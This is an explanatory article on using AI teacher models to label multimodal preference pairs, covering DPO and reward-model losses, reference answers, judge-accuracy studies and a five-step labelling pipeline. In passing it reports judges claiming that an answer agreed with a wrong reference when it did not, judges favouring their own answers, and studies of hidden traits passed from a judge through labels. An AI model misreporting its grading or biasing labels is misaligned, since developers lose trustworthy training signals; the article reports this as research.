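# Preference labels from AI models for multimodal training, and how the labelling model's errors reach the student

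## What preference labels from a teacher model are

A preference label marks which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use these labels late in training, when a language model can already write fluently, to steer it toward answers people prefer. For a multimodal model, which takes images, video or audio as well as text, the prompt is usually an image with a question about it, and the answers are text. Human annotators once supplied nearly all the labels. Now a more capable AI model, the teacher, often supplies them, and another model, the student, learns from them. This saves a great deal of money and time, but it also means the student trains on the teacher's mistakes.

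### A question about a bar chart

A bar chart shows how many bicycles a shop sold in four months: 20 in January, 35 in February, 50 in March and 40 in April. The bars have no number labels, so a reader has to read their heights against the axis. A model is asked twice which month had the highest sales and how many bicycles the shop sold that month. One answer, "March, 50", is short and correct. The other is more detailed: "Sales climbed from January to a peak of 60 in March, then eased in April, which suggests that demand is strongest in early spring." The detailed answer has the right month and describes the trend sensibly, but it gives March sales as 60 instead of 50.

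The two answers become a preference pair once somebody marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Here the short answer should be chosen, because the question asks for a number and the fuller answer gets that number wrong. When a teacher model does the marking, it receives the chart, the question and both answers. Often it also receives a reference answer that the developers take to be correct, in this case "March, 50". Chart questions like this one are ordinary training material. *DT2IT-MRM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a labelling pipeline that shows the teacher a reference answer for every prompt, took some of its questions from ChartQA and DVQA, two public collections of chart questions.

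The chosen answer in a preference label may be wrong. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, that it is often only better than the alternative. If the alternative to the fuller answer had been "April, 70", a careful annotator would have chosen the fuller answer despite its wrong number, and the label would have been right.

### What the labels train

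Developers use the labels to train a student, which is either a reward model or an answering model. A reward model takes a prompt with an answer and returns a number, higher for better answers. It can then pick the best of several answers, label more pairs, or supply the score in reinforcement learning, where a model tries out answers and training reinforces those that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the answering model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Some projects combine the two methods. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on 929,000 pairs, a little over a third of them labelled by OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then used it to build the pairs for DPO training of another model, so an error by GPT-5.2 could pass through two students.

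Reward-model training starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the probability that an annotator prefers answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ on prompt x as

P(y⁺ over y⁻ | x) = exp r(x, y⁺) / (exp r(x, y⁺) + exp r(x, y⁻)) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where r(x, y) is the reward, the number that belongs to answer y on prompt x, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

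L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

with y⁺ now standing for the chosen answer, y⁻ for the rejected one, and log for the natural logarithm.

Suppose the reward model currently gives the short answer about the bicycles 1.5 and the fuller answer 0.5. If the teacher correctly chose the short answer, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the teacher wrongly chose the fuller answer, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The pair pushes the two rewards apart with a strength of 1 − σ(difference), or 0.27 under the right label and 0.73 under the wrong one. The wrong label therefore pushes almost three times as hard as the right one when the student already ranks these two answers correctly.

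The DPO loss has the same shape, with the student's own probabilities in place of the rewards:

L = −log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the student gives to answer y on prompt x. π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the student from before this stage of training ("ref" does not mean a reference answer). A larger value of the positive constant β keeps the student closer to the copy.

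Rafailov and colleagues derive this loss from the usual aim of reinforcement learning with a reward model: a high reward without drifting far from the starting model. The best model for that aim, π, gives answer y the probability π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry loss becomes the DPO loss.

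Suppose β is 0.1 and, since training began, the student's log-probability for the short answer has risen from −3 to −1, while its log-probability for the fuller answer has fallen from −40 to −48. The expression inside σ is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1, so the loss is 0.31 if the label favours the short answer and 1.31 if it favours the fuller one, as with the reward model. Each update is meant to raise the probability of the chosen answer and lower that of the rejected one, and it gives a pair more weight the more the student's current ranking contradicts the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate. However, the formula treats a pair the teacher mislabelled the same way as a pair the student has yet to learn.

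### Learning from judgments and copying answers

A teacher can also write answers for the student to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect the teacher's answers and train the student to give them a higher probability. The loss for an answer y is −log π(y|x), which includes no rejected answer. On the chart question, the teacher would write "March, 50" and the student would learn to reproduce it. With preference labels, the student may never be trained on text the teacher wrote.

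The term "distillation" blurs the difference. Lambert's lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, which accompanies the textbook, gives the term two senses. The strict sense is training a small model to match a larger one's full probability distribution over the next word. The colloquial sense is training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which include its judgments. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) uses the colloquial sense to describe how three AI companies extracted capabilities from its Claude models without permission. It lists the collection of Claude's reasoning separately from grading tasks that made Claude serve as a reward model.

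Imitating chosen answers and training on preferences between answers can have opposite effects on a student. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested both on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same pairs from a text-only preference dataset filtered to keep only answers from models weaker than the student. Imitating the chosen answers cut the student's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training on the preferences with DPO raised it to 64.5. Imitation pulls the student toward the level of the text it copies, whereas a comparison shows it how one answer improves on another, and it can continue that improvement beyond the better answer. The labels still have to favour the better answer. In a further experiment, the same student improved slightly, to 64.3, when DPO favoured its own answers over those of a smaller model from the same family, and dropped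 to 63.2 when the researchers swapped the labels.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024) found a similar result for images with *VLFeedback*, an early dataset labelled by GPT-4V. Fine-tuning a student on GPT-4V's answers worsened its reasoning over images, while DPO on GPT-4V's judgments improved it. In practice, training on a teacher's judgments is rarely fully separate from training on its answers. GPT-4V also wrote some of the candidate answers, so DPO on its judgments raised the probability of some of its own text.

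*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a label carries one bit of information per comparison, while a written answer can hold hundreds. Labels can still pass on more than the judge's opinion of the answers. In the paper's text-only experiment, a neutral student wrote sequences of numbers, and a judge (any model that assesses answers) instructed to love a certain animal sorted them into chosen and rejected. To isolate the bias, the researchers used an unusual method, ranking each sequence by how much more probable it was under the animal-loving instructions than under neutral ones. Training on these pairs made the student more likely to name that animal as its favourite, and training on the reversed pairs made it less likely. The effect varied between animals.

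Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that subtraction and trained text-only students on a single judge's full scores. Of the 46 combinations of student, judge and animals that they could test, 17 showed a clear transfer of the judge's preference. The shifts were small; they give the example of one that changes the relative likelihood of two animal names by about 7 per cent. They detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families. Zhang and colleagues' teacher (GPT-5.2) and student (a Qwen model) also come from different families, so hidden traits are probably less of a worry there than ordinary misjudgments.

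### Why teachers took over from human annotators

Early preference training relied on people because no model could judge well enough. Lambert says this changed with GPT-4, and that its predecessor, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was not a reliable judge. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of text summaries, estimated that a label cost 6 cents from GPT-4 and 67 cents from a human annotation service.

The price gap between human and AI labels has since widened. In a lecture, Lambert puts the price of a human preference label at between $1 and more than $10 per prompt, and that of an AI label at under 1 cent. According to his textbook, a small contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. By comparison, Geng and colleagues report that GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3, an openly documented text model, cost about $10,000 for 271,000 prompts. That is nearly 4 cents a prompt, more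 than Lambert's figure for AI labels, but GPT-4o scored several answers to each prompt.

Because labels from a model cost less than human labels, they can be collected faster and in larger numbers. More than 50 annotators and 8 experts worked for two months on *MM-RLHF* (2025), a multimodal dataset with human labels. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (2025), a survey, lists it at 120,000 examples, compared with 10,000 and 1,400 for two earlier human-labelled sets. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 337,000 pairs. In image generation, *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) reports that labelling with GPT-4V took about 15 days. An earlier dataset had needed 57 trained annotators. Each request to GPT-4V ranked four images on one criterion, which gave six pairs.

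*DA-DPO* (2026) describes both human annotation and running large models as prohibitively expensive at scale, and discusses methods that need no judge. One method corrupts the image and uses the answer to the corrupted version as the rejected answer. For the bicycle chart, this could mean blurring the bars. Geng and colleagues also did without GPT-4o. They always marked a 3-billion-parameter model's answer as chosen over a 1.5-billion-parameter model's, regardless of what the answers were, and the resulting student matched Tülu 3's average score across 11 benchmarks.

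Some developers still value human labels. *MM-RLHF* uses labels from paid human annotators because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was much worse than human experts at comparing answers. Lambert notes in a lecture that leading AI companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### Where errors can enter

Suppose the dataset's reference answer to the bicycle question is "March, 60", which is wrong. A teacher that trusts the reference will choose the fuller answer, even if it compares the answers with the reference correctly. Zhang and colleagues allow for such errors in their grading instructions for GPT-5.2. They warn the model that the standard answer may contain errors, and tell it to examine the image and write its own answer before it scores any others.

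**The teacher's judgment.** Even with a sound reference, the teacher may misread the chart, or detect a wrong number in a response and still prefer that response for its richer prose. These errors are usually measured by label accuracy, the share of labels that match a trusted judgment, such as that of careful human annotators. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024), a theoretical study with text-only experiments, models them as random swaps of the chosen and rejected responses, with a fixed probability below one half whatever the pair contains. This describes random error but not systematic error, which recurs with some feature of the pair, as when a teacher favours long answers. Lambert's lecture repeats a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels have little noise and more bias.

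**What the student learns.** A preference label shows which answer was chosen but not why. If the correct answer happens to be the shorter one in most pairs, a student may learn to be brief without getting any better at reading charts. Geng and colleagues produced an extreme, text-only example. They took a small Llama model that used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. Every label was correct by their rule, but the trained model produced 81.1 headings per answer, making nearly every word a heading.

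The student can also outperform its teacher. After training on the 337,000 pairs from GPT-5.2 alone, Zhang and colleagues' reward model picked the right answer in 78.7 per cent of cases across three benchmarks, compared with 74.1 per cent for GPT-5.2. This is partly because the pipeline kept only pairs on which two rounds of scoring agreed, though the student still reached 76.9 per cent without that filter. Much of the remaining gain probably comes from the reference answers, which GPT-5.2 was given when it labelled the pairs.

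## Choosing reference answers, and what wrong ones do

GPT-5.2 had a reference answer for every question when it labelled pairs for Zhang and colleagues. The teacher could then check which of two answers agreed with the reference, which is easier than working out what is true. This only helps if the reference is right, and many references are wrong or incomplete. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how judges behave with good references, bad references and none. All four used only text, so they can show how a judge weighs a reference against what it learned in training, but not how a teacher weighs one against an image.

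### Judging with and without a reference

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked whether a model can judge answers to questions that it cannot answer itself. Six models, from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4o, each answered 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 answers. Analysts at a financial services company wrote 160 of the questions from scratch, together with reference answers, taking about an hour per question. One asks how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts. The other 40 are the maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models. The graders marked an answer incorrect if it contained any mistake. The researchers dropped the 14 per cent of cases in which the graders reached no clear verdict.

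The researchers built 604 pairs from the rest, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave five verdicts per order, and the majority counted. If its choice changed with the order, the result was a tie. The researchers report agreement with the human graders as kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement.

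They then split the questions by whether the judge itself had answered them correctly. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, it judged well without a reference, with a kappa of 0.78. On those it had answered wrongly, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, and 0.83 with a human-written one. The other four judges also did far better with a human reference, and none gained from using its own answer. The table gives each judge's kappa on the questions it had answered wrongly.

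| Judge | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

An average over all the questions would hide the fact that self-written references made the labels on the hardest questions worse. GPT-4o had answered about 70 per cent of the questions correctly, and on those, using its own answers as references raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86. Over all the pairs, its F1, another measure of agreement, rose from 0.82 to 0.86.

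A good reference can also make up for a weaker judge. In a second task, where judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while the much more capable GPT-4o reached 0.47 without any. Reward models, which score answers without a reference, did poorly at picking the correct answer from a pair, and the best of five leading ones reached 0.44.

This study probably makes the human references look slightly better than they are. The human graders were told to grade as if the references were correct, and the judges' prompt described the same references as always correct. If a reference contained an error, people and judges could agree on the same wrong verdict. The analysts reviewed one another's references to prevent this, but small errors remain. In one published example, the question is about securities worth $550,750,000, but the reference answer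 uses $550,744,248.99, a difference too small to change the result.

### What a wrong reference does to the verdict

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that come with MT-Bench's 40 maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues checked them and found that 15 of the 40 were either wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives ½ × |0 − 3 − 3| = 3. GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, computed ½ × |0 + 3 − 3| = 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line and form no triangle. MT-Bench shows judges these references by default, and a judge that follows this one will mark the correct area as wrong.

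To measure the effect, people edited correct references so that they kept their style but reached a false conclusion. The researchers also tried random references, taken from other questions, and GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed as correct. This comparison covers only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, and combines all five judges:

| Reference shown to the judge | Kappa |
|---|---|
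| Human-written | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o answer, confirmed by people | 0.61 |
| Random (from another question) | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error are 0.06 to 0.08, so chance may explain the difference between human references and confirmed GPT-4o answers, and the difference between random references and none. The drop to 0.21 is far outside those margins. A random reference probably does little harm because the judge can detect that it belongs to another question, whereas a wrong reference addresses the right question in the expected style.

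Wrong references did nearly all of their harm on questions that the judge could answer itself, where they cut kappa from 0.56 to 0.22. Judges sometimes followed the wrong reference even when they knew the correct answer. On questions that the judge had answered wrongly, kappa was already low without a reference, at 0.22, and was 0.24 with a wrong one.

When judges graded one answer at a time, wrong references mostly caused them to reject correct answers and rarely caused them to accept incorrect ones. A wrong reference contradicts every correct answer, and an incorrect answer agrees with it only by making the same mistake. In a preference pair, a wrong reference will therefore often contradict both answers and leave the teacher to choose on other grounds, such as style. It reverses the label most directly when one answer shares its error, as the fuller answer about the bicycles does when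 the reference gives March sales as 60. Shared errors are more likely when related models wrote the reference and the candidate answers, since such models tend to make the same mistakes.

These results give a rough estimate of the share of wrong references a developer can tolerate. Kappa was 0.61 with confirmed model answers as references, 0.21 with wrong references and 0.46 with no reference. If a share p of the references is wrong, average kappa is about 0.61 − 0.40p, which falls to 0.46 when p is 0.375. Above that share, it would be better to give the judge no reference. The estimate is crude because kappas do not average exactly and the errors in the experiment were deliberate. By coincidence, 15 out of 40 is also 37.5 per cent, though some of those 15 MT-Bench references had the right final answer.

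Judges do not always follow a wrong reference. One reference swapped the definitions of an annuity, a product that pays a steady income, and an IRA, an American retirement savings account. GPT-4o pointed out the error and accepted a correct answer, even though its prompt ruled out errors in the reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw GPT-4o do this several times but never saw another judge do it. More often, when a judge accepted an answer that contradicted a wrong reference, it had claimed that the two agreed.

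### Telling the judge how to use a reference

Adding a reference answer to the prompt helps little unless the prompt also explains how to use it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models as judges on five datasets of human-labelled answer pairs. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges, wrote the references. Label accuracy, averaged over the judges, the datasets and both orders of the answers, was 72.3 per cent with a standard prompt and no reference, 74.0 per cent when the reference was supplied without instructions, and 79.1 per cent when the prompt explained how to use it.

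The instructions describe the reference as effective and factually correct. They tell the judge to check each answer's facts against it, compare how closely each answer matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. They also ask for brevity and close attention to the user's request, which could help without any reference. To separate the two effects, Shi and colleagues wrote a careful prompt that asks about similar qualities without a reference. It scored 73.7 per cent, so better wording alone added 1.4 points and the guided use of a reference added another 5.4.

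With the standard prompt, the source of the reference answer hardly affected how well the judges did. Judges that first wrote their own reference answers scored 73.3 per cent, less than a point below their score with GPT-4o's answers. They probably made little use of either.

The gain was largest on a dataset of pairs designed to mislead judges. A polished answer that misses the point is easier to spot beside a correct one. Accuracy on this dataset was 61.7 per cent without a reference, 66.3 per cent with one supplied and 74.9 per cent with instructions. On MT-Bench pairs, the corresponding scores were 74.6, 74.5 and 76.7 per cent.

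However, a judge that relies on a reference also favours its style. When Shi and colleagues changed the prompt to ask which answer was more similar to the reference in meaning and style, accuracy was still 77.7 per cent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from preferring answers that resemble GPT-4o's. For the bicycle chart, a judge given the reference "March, 50" would mark down a longer answer that had the right number and also described the trend. This makes sense if users want only the number, but a student trained on many such labels may learn to leave out explanations that users would like.

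References also raised the agreement between any two judges, from 76.6 per cent of pairs without references to 81.4 per cent with guided references. This is an improvement when the references are good, but when one is wrong, several judges are likely to make the same mistake, so a vote among them gives less protection than it seems to.

Shi and colleagues also used the labels for training. They fine-tuned two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, on references written by the larger DeepSeek-V3. Each model then labelled pairs of answers with the references in view and trained on its own labels with DPO. Scores were on average 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 higher on Arena-Hard than with the same procedure without references during labelling. In both tests, a language model compares answers. The results were about as good as training on labels from ArmoRM, a reward model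 that needs its own preference data.

### When the reference contradicts what the teacher knows

A reference may conflict with the answer a teacher would give without it. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) created such conflicts on purpose. It took factual questions from four public datasets, including SciQ, a collection of science questions, and gave each one a false reference alongside the true one. For the question of who won the best goalkeeper award at the 2006 football World Cup, the true reference is Gianluigi Buffon. A "random swap" replaced his name with Joyce John II, a name from another question in the same dataset. A "plausible swap" used Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper at the tournament.

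They also wrote an answer to match each reference and had 13 judges grade every combination of reference and answer, one answer at a time. Accuracy in this study means following the supplied reference, whether or not it is true. If the reference names Joyce John II, a judge gets a point for accepting Joyce John II and another for rejecting Buffon.

In the random-swap test on SciQ, every judge scored above 90 per cent when given true references, but most judges' scores fell sharply when the references were false, as these selected results show.

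| Judge | True reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.5% | 57.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 95.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

Size alone does not make a judge better at following false references. In Lee and colleagues' tests on SciQ, the larger the Qwen 2.5 model, the less it followed them. But Lee and colleagues go further than their results support when they conclude that more capable judges are no better at this, and that the weakness is a fundamental limitation of current judges. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the same test, and never more than 2.8 on any of the four datasets with either kind of swap. Training a model to reason before it answers may explain part of the difference. The reasoning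 version of Qwen 3 30B followed false references far more often than the ordinary version of the same size, although for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 the improvement on SciQ was only from 54.7 to 58.3 per cent. Recent teachers probably behave more like GPT-5, which appeared in August 2025, than like GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues' teacher, for example, was GPT-5's successor, GPT-5.2.

The judges that ignored false references were relying on their own knowledge. When the replacement reference was an answer that the judge itself had given and the dataset counted as wrong, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared. Judges were more likely to ignore a reference that named a famous person than one that named an obscure person. They ignored references less often on questions whose answers change quickly, where their own knowledge is presumably weaker. A chart of one shop's bicycle sales may resemble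 those fast-changing facts, since no model is likely to have memorised it. A multimodal teacher's only reason to doubt a wrong reference would then be its own reading of the chart. None of the four studies tested this.

Changing the prompt helped only partly. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o lost 48.7 points to random swaps on SciQ. Telling it explicitly to grade only by the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step before grading increased the loss to 66.2 points, although for plausible swaps it reduced the loss from 22.0 to 17.8. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning had turned a correct verdict on a random swap into an incorrect one. In all of them, GPT-4o had relied on its own knowledge. One false reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o correctly identified the enemy as Shere Khan and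 rejected the answer that matched the reference.

### Following a reference or catching its mistakes

Lee and colleagues treat a judge that overrules its reference as a failure. This makes sense in the setting they study, because facts change after a model's training ends and some tests deliberately use false statements, so whoever runs the test needs a judge that applies the standard it is given. When the verdicts become training data, however, the chosen answer needs to actually be better. GPT-4o's verdict on the annuity question was correct, so it counted in the model's favour in Krumdick and colleagues' measurements, but the same behaviour would have counted as an error in Lee and colleagues' study.

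Lee and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how false references would affect preference labels. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-5 accepted the false answer that matched the false reference 98.8 per cent of the time and rejected the true answer 91.8 per cent of the time. It must therefore have done both on at least 98.8 + 91.8 − 100 = 90.6 per cent of the questions. If a developer paired each question's two answers and marked the accepted one as chosen, the labels for those questions would all be wrong.

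GPT-4o accepted the false answer only 14.0 per cent of the time, so at most 14.0 per cent of its labels would be reversed in this way. It rejected the true answer 85.5 per cent of the time. For most pairs it therefore rejected both answers, one for being false and the other for contradicting the reference, and a developer can discard those pairs. GPT-4o scored much lower than GPT-5 in this experiment but would have produced far fewer wrong labels.

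GPT-4o gave less protection against plausible errors. It accepted the false answer 60.5 per cent of the time and rejected the true one 93.7 per cent of the time, which would reverse at least 54.2 per cent of the labels. GPT-5 would reverse at least 96.2 per cent, even though Lee and colleagues kept only plausible swaps that every judge, including GPT-5, had identified as incorrect when asked directly. Real mistakes in a dataset are more often plausible, such as misreading a bar as 60 instead of 50, than obviously wrong, such as giving a monarch's name instead of a number.

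A teacher that overrules references freely makes the opposite mistake. It will reject correct references on questions where its own belief is wrong, and those are the questions on which it most needs one. Which tendency does less harm depends on whether the reference or the teacher is more likely to be right. Let r be the probability that the reference is right and t the probability that the teacher's own answer is, and suppose that they make their mistakes independently. When exactly one of them is right, the chance that it is the reference is

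r(1 − t) / (r(1 − t) + t(1 − r))

which is above one half whenever r is larger than t. If 95 per cent of references and 80 per cent of the teacher's answers are right, the reference wins 83 per cent of these disagreements. For the original MT-Bench questions the balance tips the other way. There, 62.5 per cent of the references were sound, while people judged 75 per cent of GPT-4o's answers correct. GPT-4o would be right in about 64 per cent of the disagreements. In practice the mistakes are not independent, since a model and a reference written by a related model will often be wrong together.

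Zhang and colleagues sought a middle course by warning GPT-5.2 that the standard answer may be wrong. The judges in the text-only studies had no such warning. Lee and colleagues' standard prompt, a template OpenAI published for grading factual answers, requires a correct answer to match the reference.

### References that leave out correct answers

A true but incomplete reference can still produce wrong verdicts. Suppose a question about the bicycle chart asks in which months the shop sold at least 40 bicycles, and the reference lists only "March". The correct answer, "March and April", then looks wrong.

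In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had a language model grade 624 answers to factual questions as right or wrong using only reference answers, then compared its grades with human labels. The model accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly because the references were incomplete.

They found a similar imbalance in EVOUNA, a public collection of model answers to trivia questions, judged against reference answers. Their annotators saw only the question and the model's answer, and looked up the facts themselves. They estimate that about 30 per cent of the answers EVOUNA marks as incorrect are factually correct, while only about 4 per cent of those it marks as correct are wrong. Some of its reference answers had also gone out of date.

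A match with a reference is therefore strong evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong. In a preference pair, one correct answer may match the reference while another does not. The student then learns to prefer the listed answer, although both are right. If the unlisted correct answer is paired with a wrong one, neither matches the reference, and the teacher has to decide without it. Running the same judge more times will not fix this because, as Feng and colleagues point out, averaging reduces random variation between runs but leaves consistent errors unchanged.

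Their own grader, FactForm, first uses one model call to turn passages from Wikipedia into a short note on the facts. The search for these passages uses only the question, so the answer being graded cannot influence the evidence. An answer that matches the reference normally receives full marks. If it doesn't match, the judge grades it against the note, using its own knowledge where the note doesn't cover the answer. A false statement about what the question asks lowers the score even if the answer matches.

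On new EVOUNA answers, this reduced the average score lost by correct answers from 0.198 to 0.082 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a judge that was given only the references and marked answers right or wrong. The average score of incorrect answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073, so FactForm is also somewhat more lenient towards mistakes. An encyclopedia would not help with many questions about images. For example, only the chart records how many bicycles the shop sold. The independent evidence would have to come from the image, perhaps through a second model that reads the chart without access to the reference or the answers.

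### Where to get references

References written by human experts gave the highest agreement in Krumdick and colleagues' study. Shi and colleagues found that human references improved even GPT-4o as a judge, so they can help a teacher that is already among the best available. The main obstacle is the time they take to write. At the analysts' rate of about an hour per question, 100,000 questions would take around 50 person-years. That hour included writing and checking a difficult finance question, and reading a bar chart takes much less time, but references for a large multimodal dataset would still be a major project.

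**Existing datasets** supply references at almost no cost, and Zhang and colleagues took theirs from such collections. The quality of these references depends on who or what wrote them. GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's, and more than a third of those that Krumdick and colleagues checked had errors. EVOUNA's were usually right but often incomplete. In some image datasets, a program drew the charts from tables of numbers, so the references can come from the tables and nobody has to read values off the charts.

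**Model answers that people have checked** came close to human-written ones, with a kappa of 0.61 compared with 0.69. Krumdick and colleagues recommend at least this much checking, and conclude that people do not need to write the references themselves. However, checking leaves only the correct answers, and GPT-4o answered 68 per cent of the finance questions correctly. A person or a better model would still have to supply references for the remaining third, which are the questions on which GPT-4o most needed them.

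Judges may also favour their own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' study, judges wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and this bias was worse when they used their own references than when they used none. Human references reduced it. The study did not establish whether human checking removes the problem, so it seems safer to take references from a model that did not write the candidate answers.

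**Unchecked model answers** are the cheapest option for new questions, and they can work well when the model that writes them is clearly stronger than the judge. Shi and colleagues treated GPT-4o's answers as correct and still gained almost seven points over a standard prompt without references. But a developer whose teacher is the strongest available model has no stronger model to write the references. If the teacher writes its own, they will repeat its mistakes. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that the teacher will not catch these mistakes, because judges readily followed false references that matched their own beliefs.

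A developer who can afford to check only some of the references should start with those for the difficult questions. A human reference raised GPT-4o's kappa by 0.14 on questions it could answer and by 0.53 on questions it could not. Developers rarely know in advance which questions will be difficult, but disagreement between two strong models' answers is a reasonable first sign.

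## Producing the labels step by step

To turn references into preference labels, developers also need answers to compare and a rule for comparing them. Zhang and colleagues produced the labels in five steps, each aimed at a particular kind of error, and measured what two of the steps contributed.

### Questions and candidate answers

The pipeline starts from image questions that already have reference answers. Zhang and colleagues took them from 17 public datasets covering photographs, charts, maps, documents, school science, geometry and unsafe requests. The reference answers are meant to help with questions GPT-5.2 could not answer itself. Most of these datasets contain questions with one right answer, which may limit what the labels teach. On VL-RewardBench, a test of how well models compare answers about images, the finished reward model picked the preferred answer in 91.3 per cent of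 comparisons about invented visual details but only 63.0 per cent of those about general requests.

For each question, the pipeline picks one model at random from a pool of six and has it write several different answers. The pool ranges from small open models, such as Qwen2.5-VL 7B, to OpenAI's GPT-5-chat. All the answers to a question come from the same model so that writing style doesn't reveal which one is preferred. If a strong model and a weak one answered the same question, the strong model's answer would usually win, and a student could learn to recognise its phrasing instead of checking the image. Zhang and colleagues see this flaw in MM-RLHF, the human-labelled dataset, whose answers came from a fixed set of models.

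The drawback is that one model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it misreads the March bar as 60 in every attempt, the teacher has no correct answer to choose.

### Scoring the answers together

GPT-5.2 next receives the image, the question, the reference and all the candidate answers in one prompt. This is listwise scoring. It follows a fixed sequence:

1. It writes its own complete answer to the question.
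2. It gives each of six criteria a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. It comments on each candidate and scores it from 0 to 10 on every criterion.

The overall score is the weighted average, S = Σ wₘsₘ, where wₘ is the weight of criterion m and sₘ is the score on that criterion.

The criteria are accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language quality, creativity and ethics. Accuracy depends on whether the answer contains anything that conflicts with the image or does not appear in it. Completeness covers any analysis the question needs as well as the answer itself. If a question does not call for creativity or raise ethical issues, every answer gets 10 on those criteria. These equal scores do not affect the ranking, but any weight on them narrows the gap between the answers' overall scores.

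Scoring each criterion separately should keep GPT-5.2 from judging an answer on a general impression, which could lead it to miss a wrong number in polished prose. Because the weights are adjustable, the same criteria work for both a geometry problem and a photo caption. The prompt also includes an instruction not to treat an answer's position or length as a sign of quality.

GPT-5.2 writes its own answer because, according to the prompt, "the standard answer may contain errors". However, the prompt already includes this reference answer, so GPT-5.2's answer is not independent of it. The prompt also opens with a request for a comparison with the reference, which is described as human-generated. A stricter design would collect GPT-5.2's answer before showing it the reference, but this would require an extra request per question.

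### How the weights can decide the label

Suppose GPT-5.2 scores the two answers about the bicycle chart, detects the wrong number in the fuller one, and marks that answer down for accuracy.

| Criterion | Weight | "March, 50" | Fuller answer, with 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.40 | 10 | 5 |
| Helpfulness | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| Completeness | 0.15 | 5 | 10 |
| Language quality | 0.15 | 7 | 10 |
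| Creativity | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| Ethics | 0.05 | 10 | 10 |
| **Overall** | 1.00 | **8.4** | **7.6** |

The short answer wins, as it should. If GPT-5.2 instead moves 0.20 of the weight from accuracy to completeness, accuracy counts for 0.20 and completeness for 0.35. With the same criterion scores, the short answer drops to 7.4 and the fuller one rises to 8.6. This flips the label, even though GPT-5.2 has read the chart correctly and spotted the mistake.

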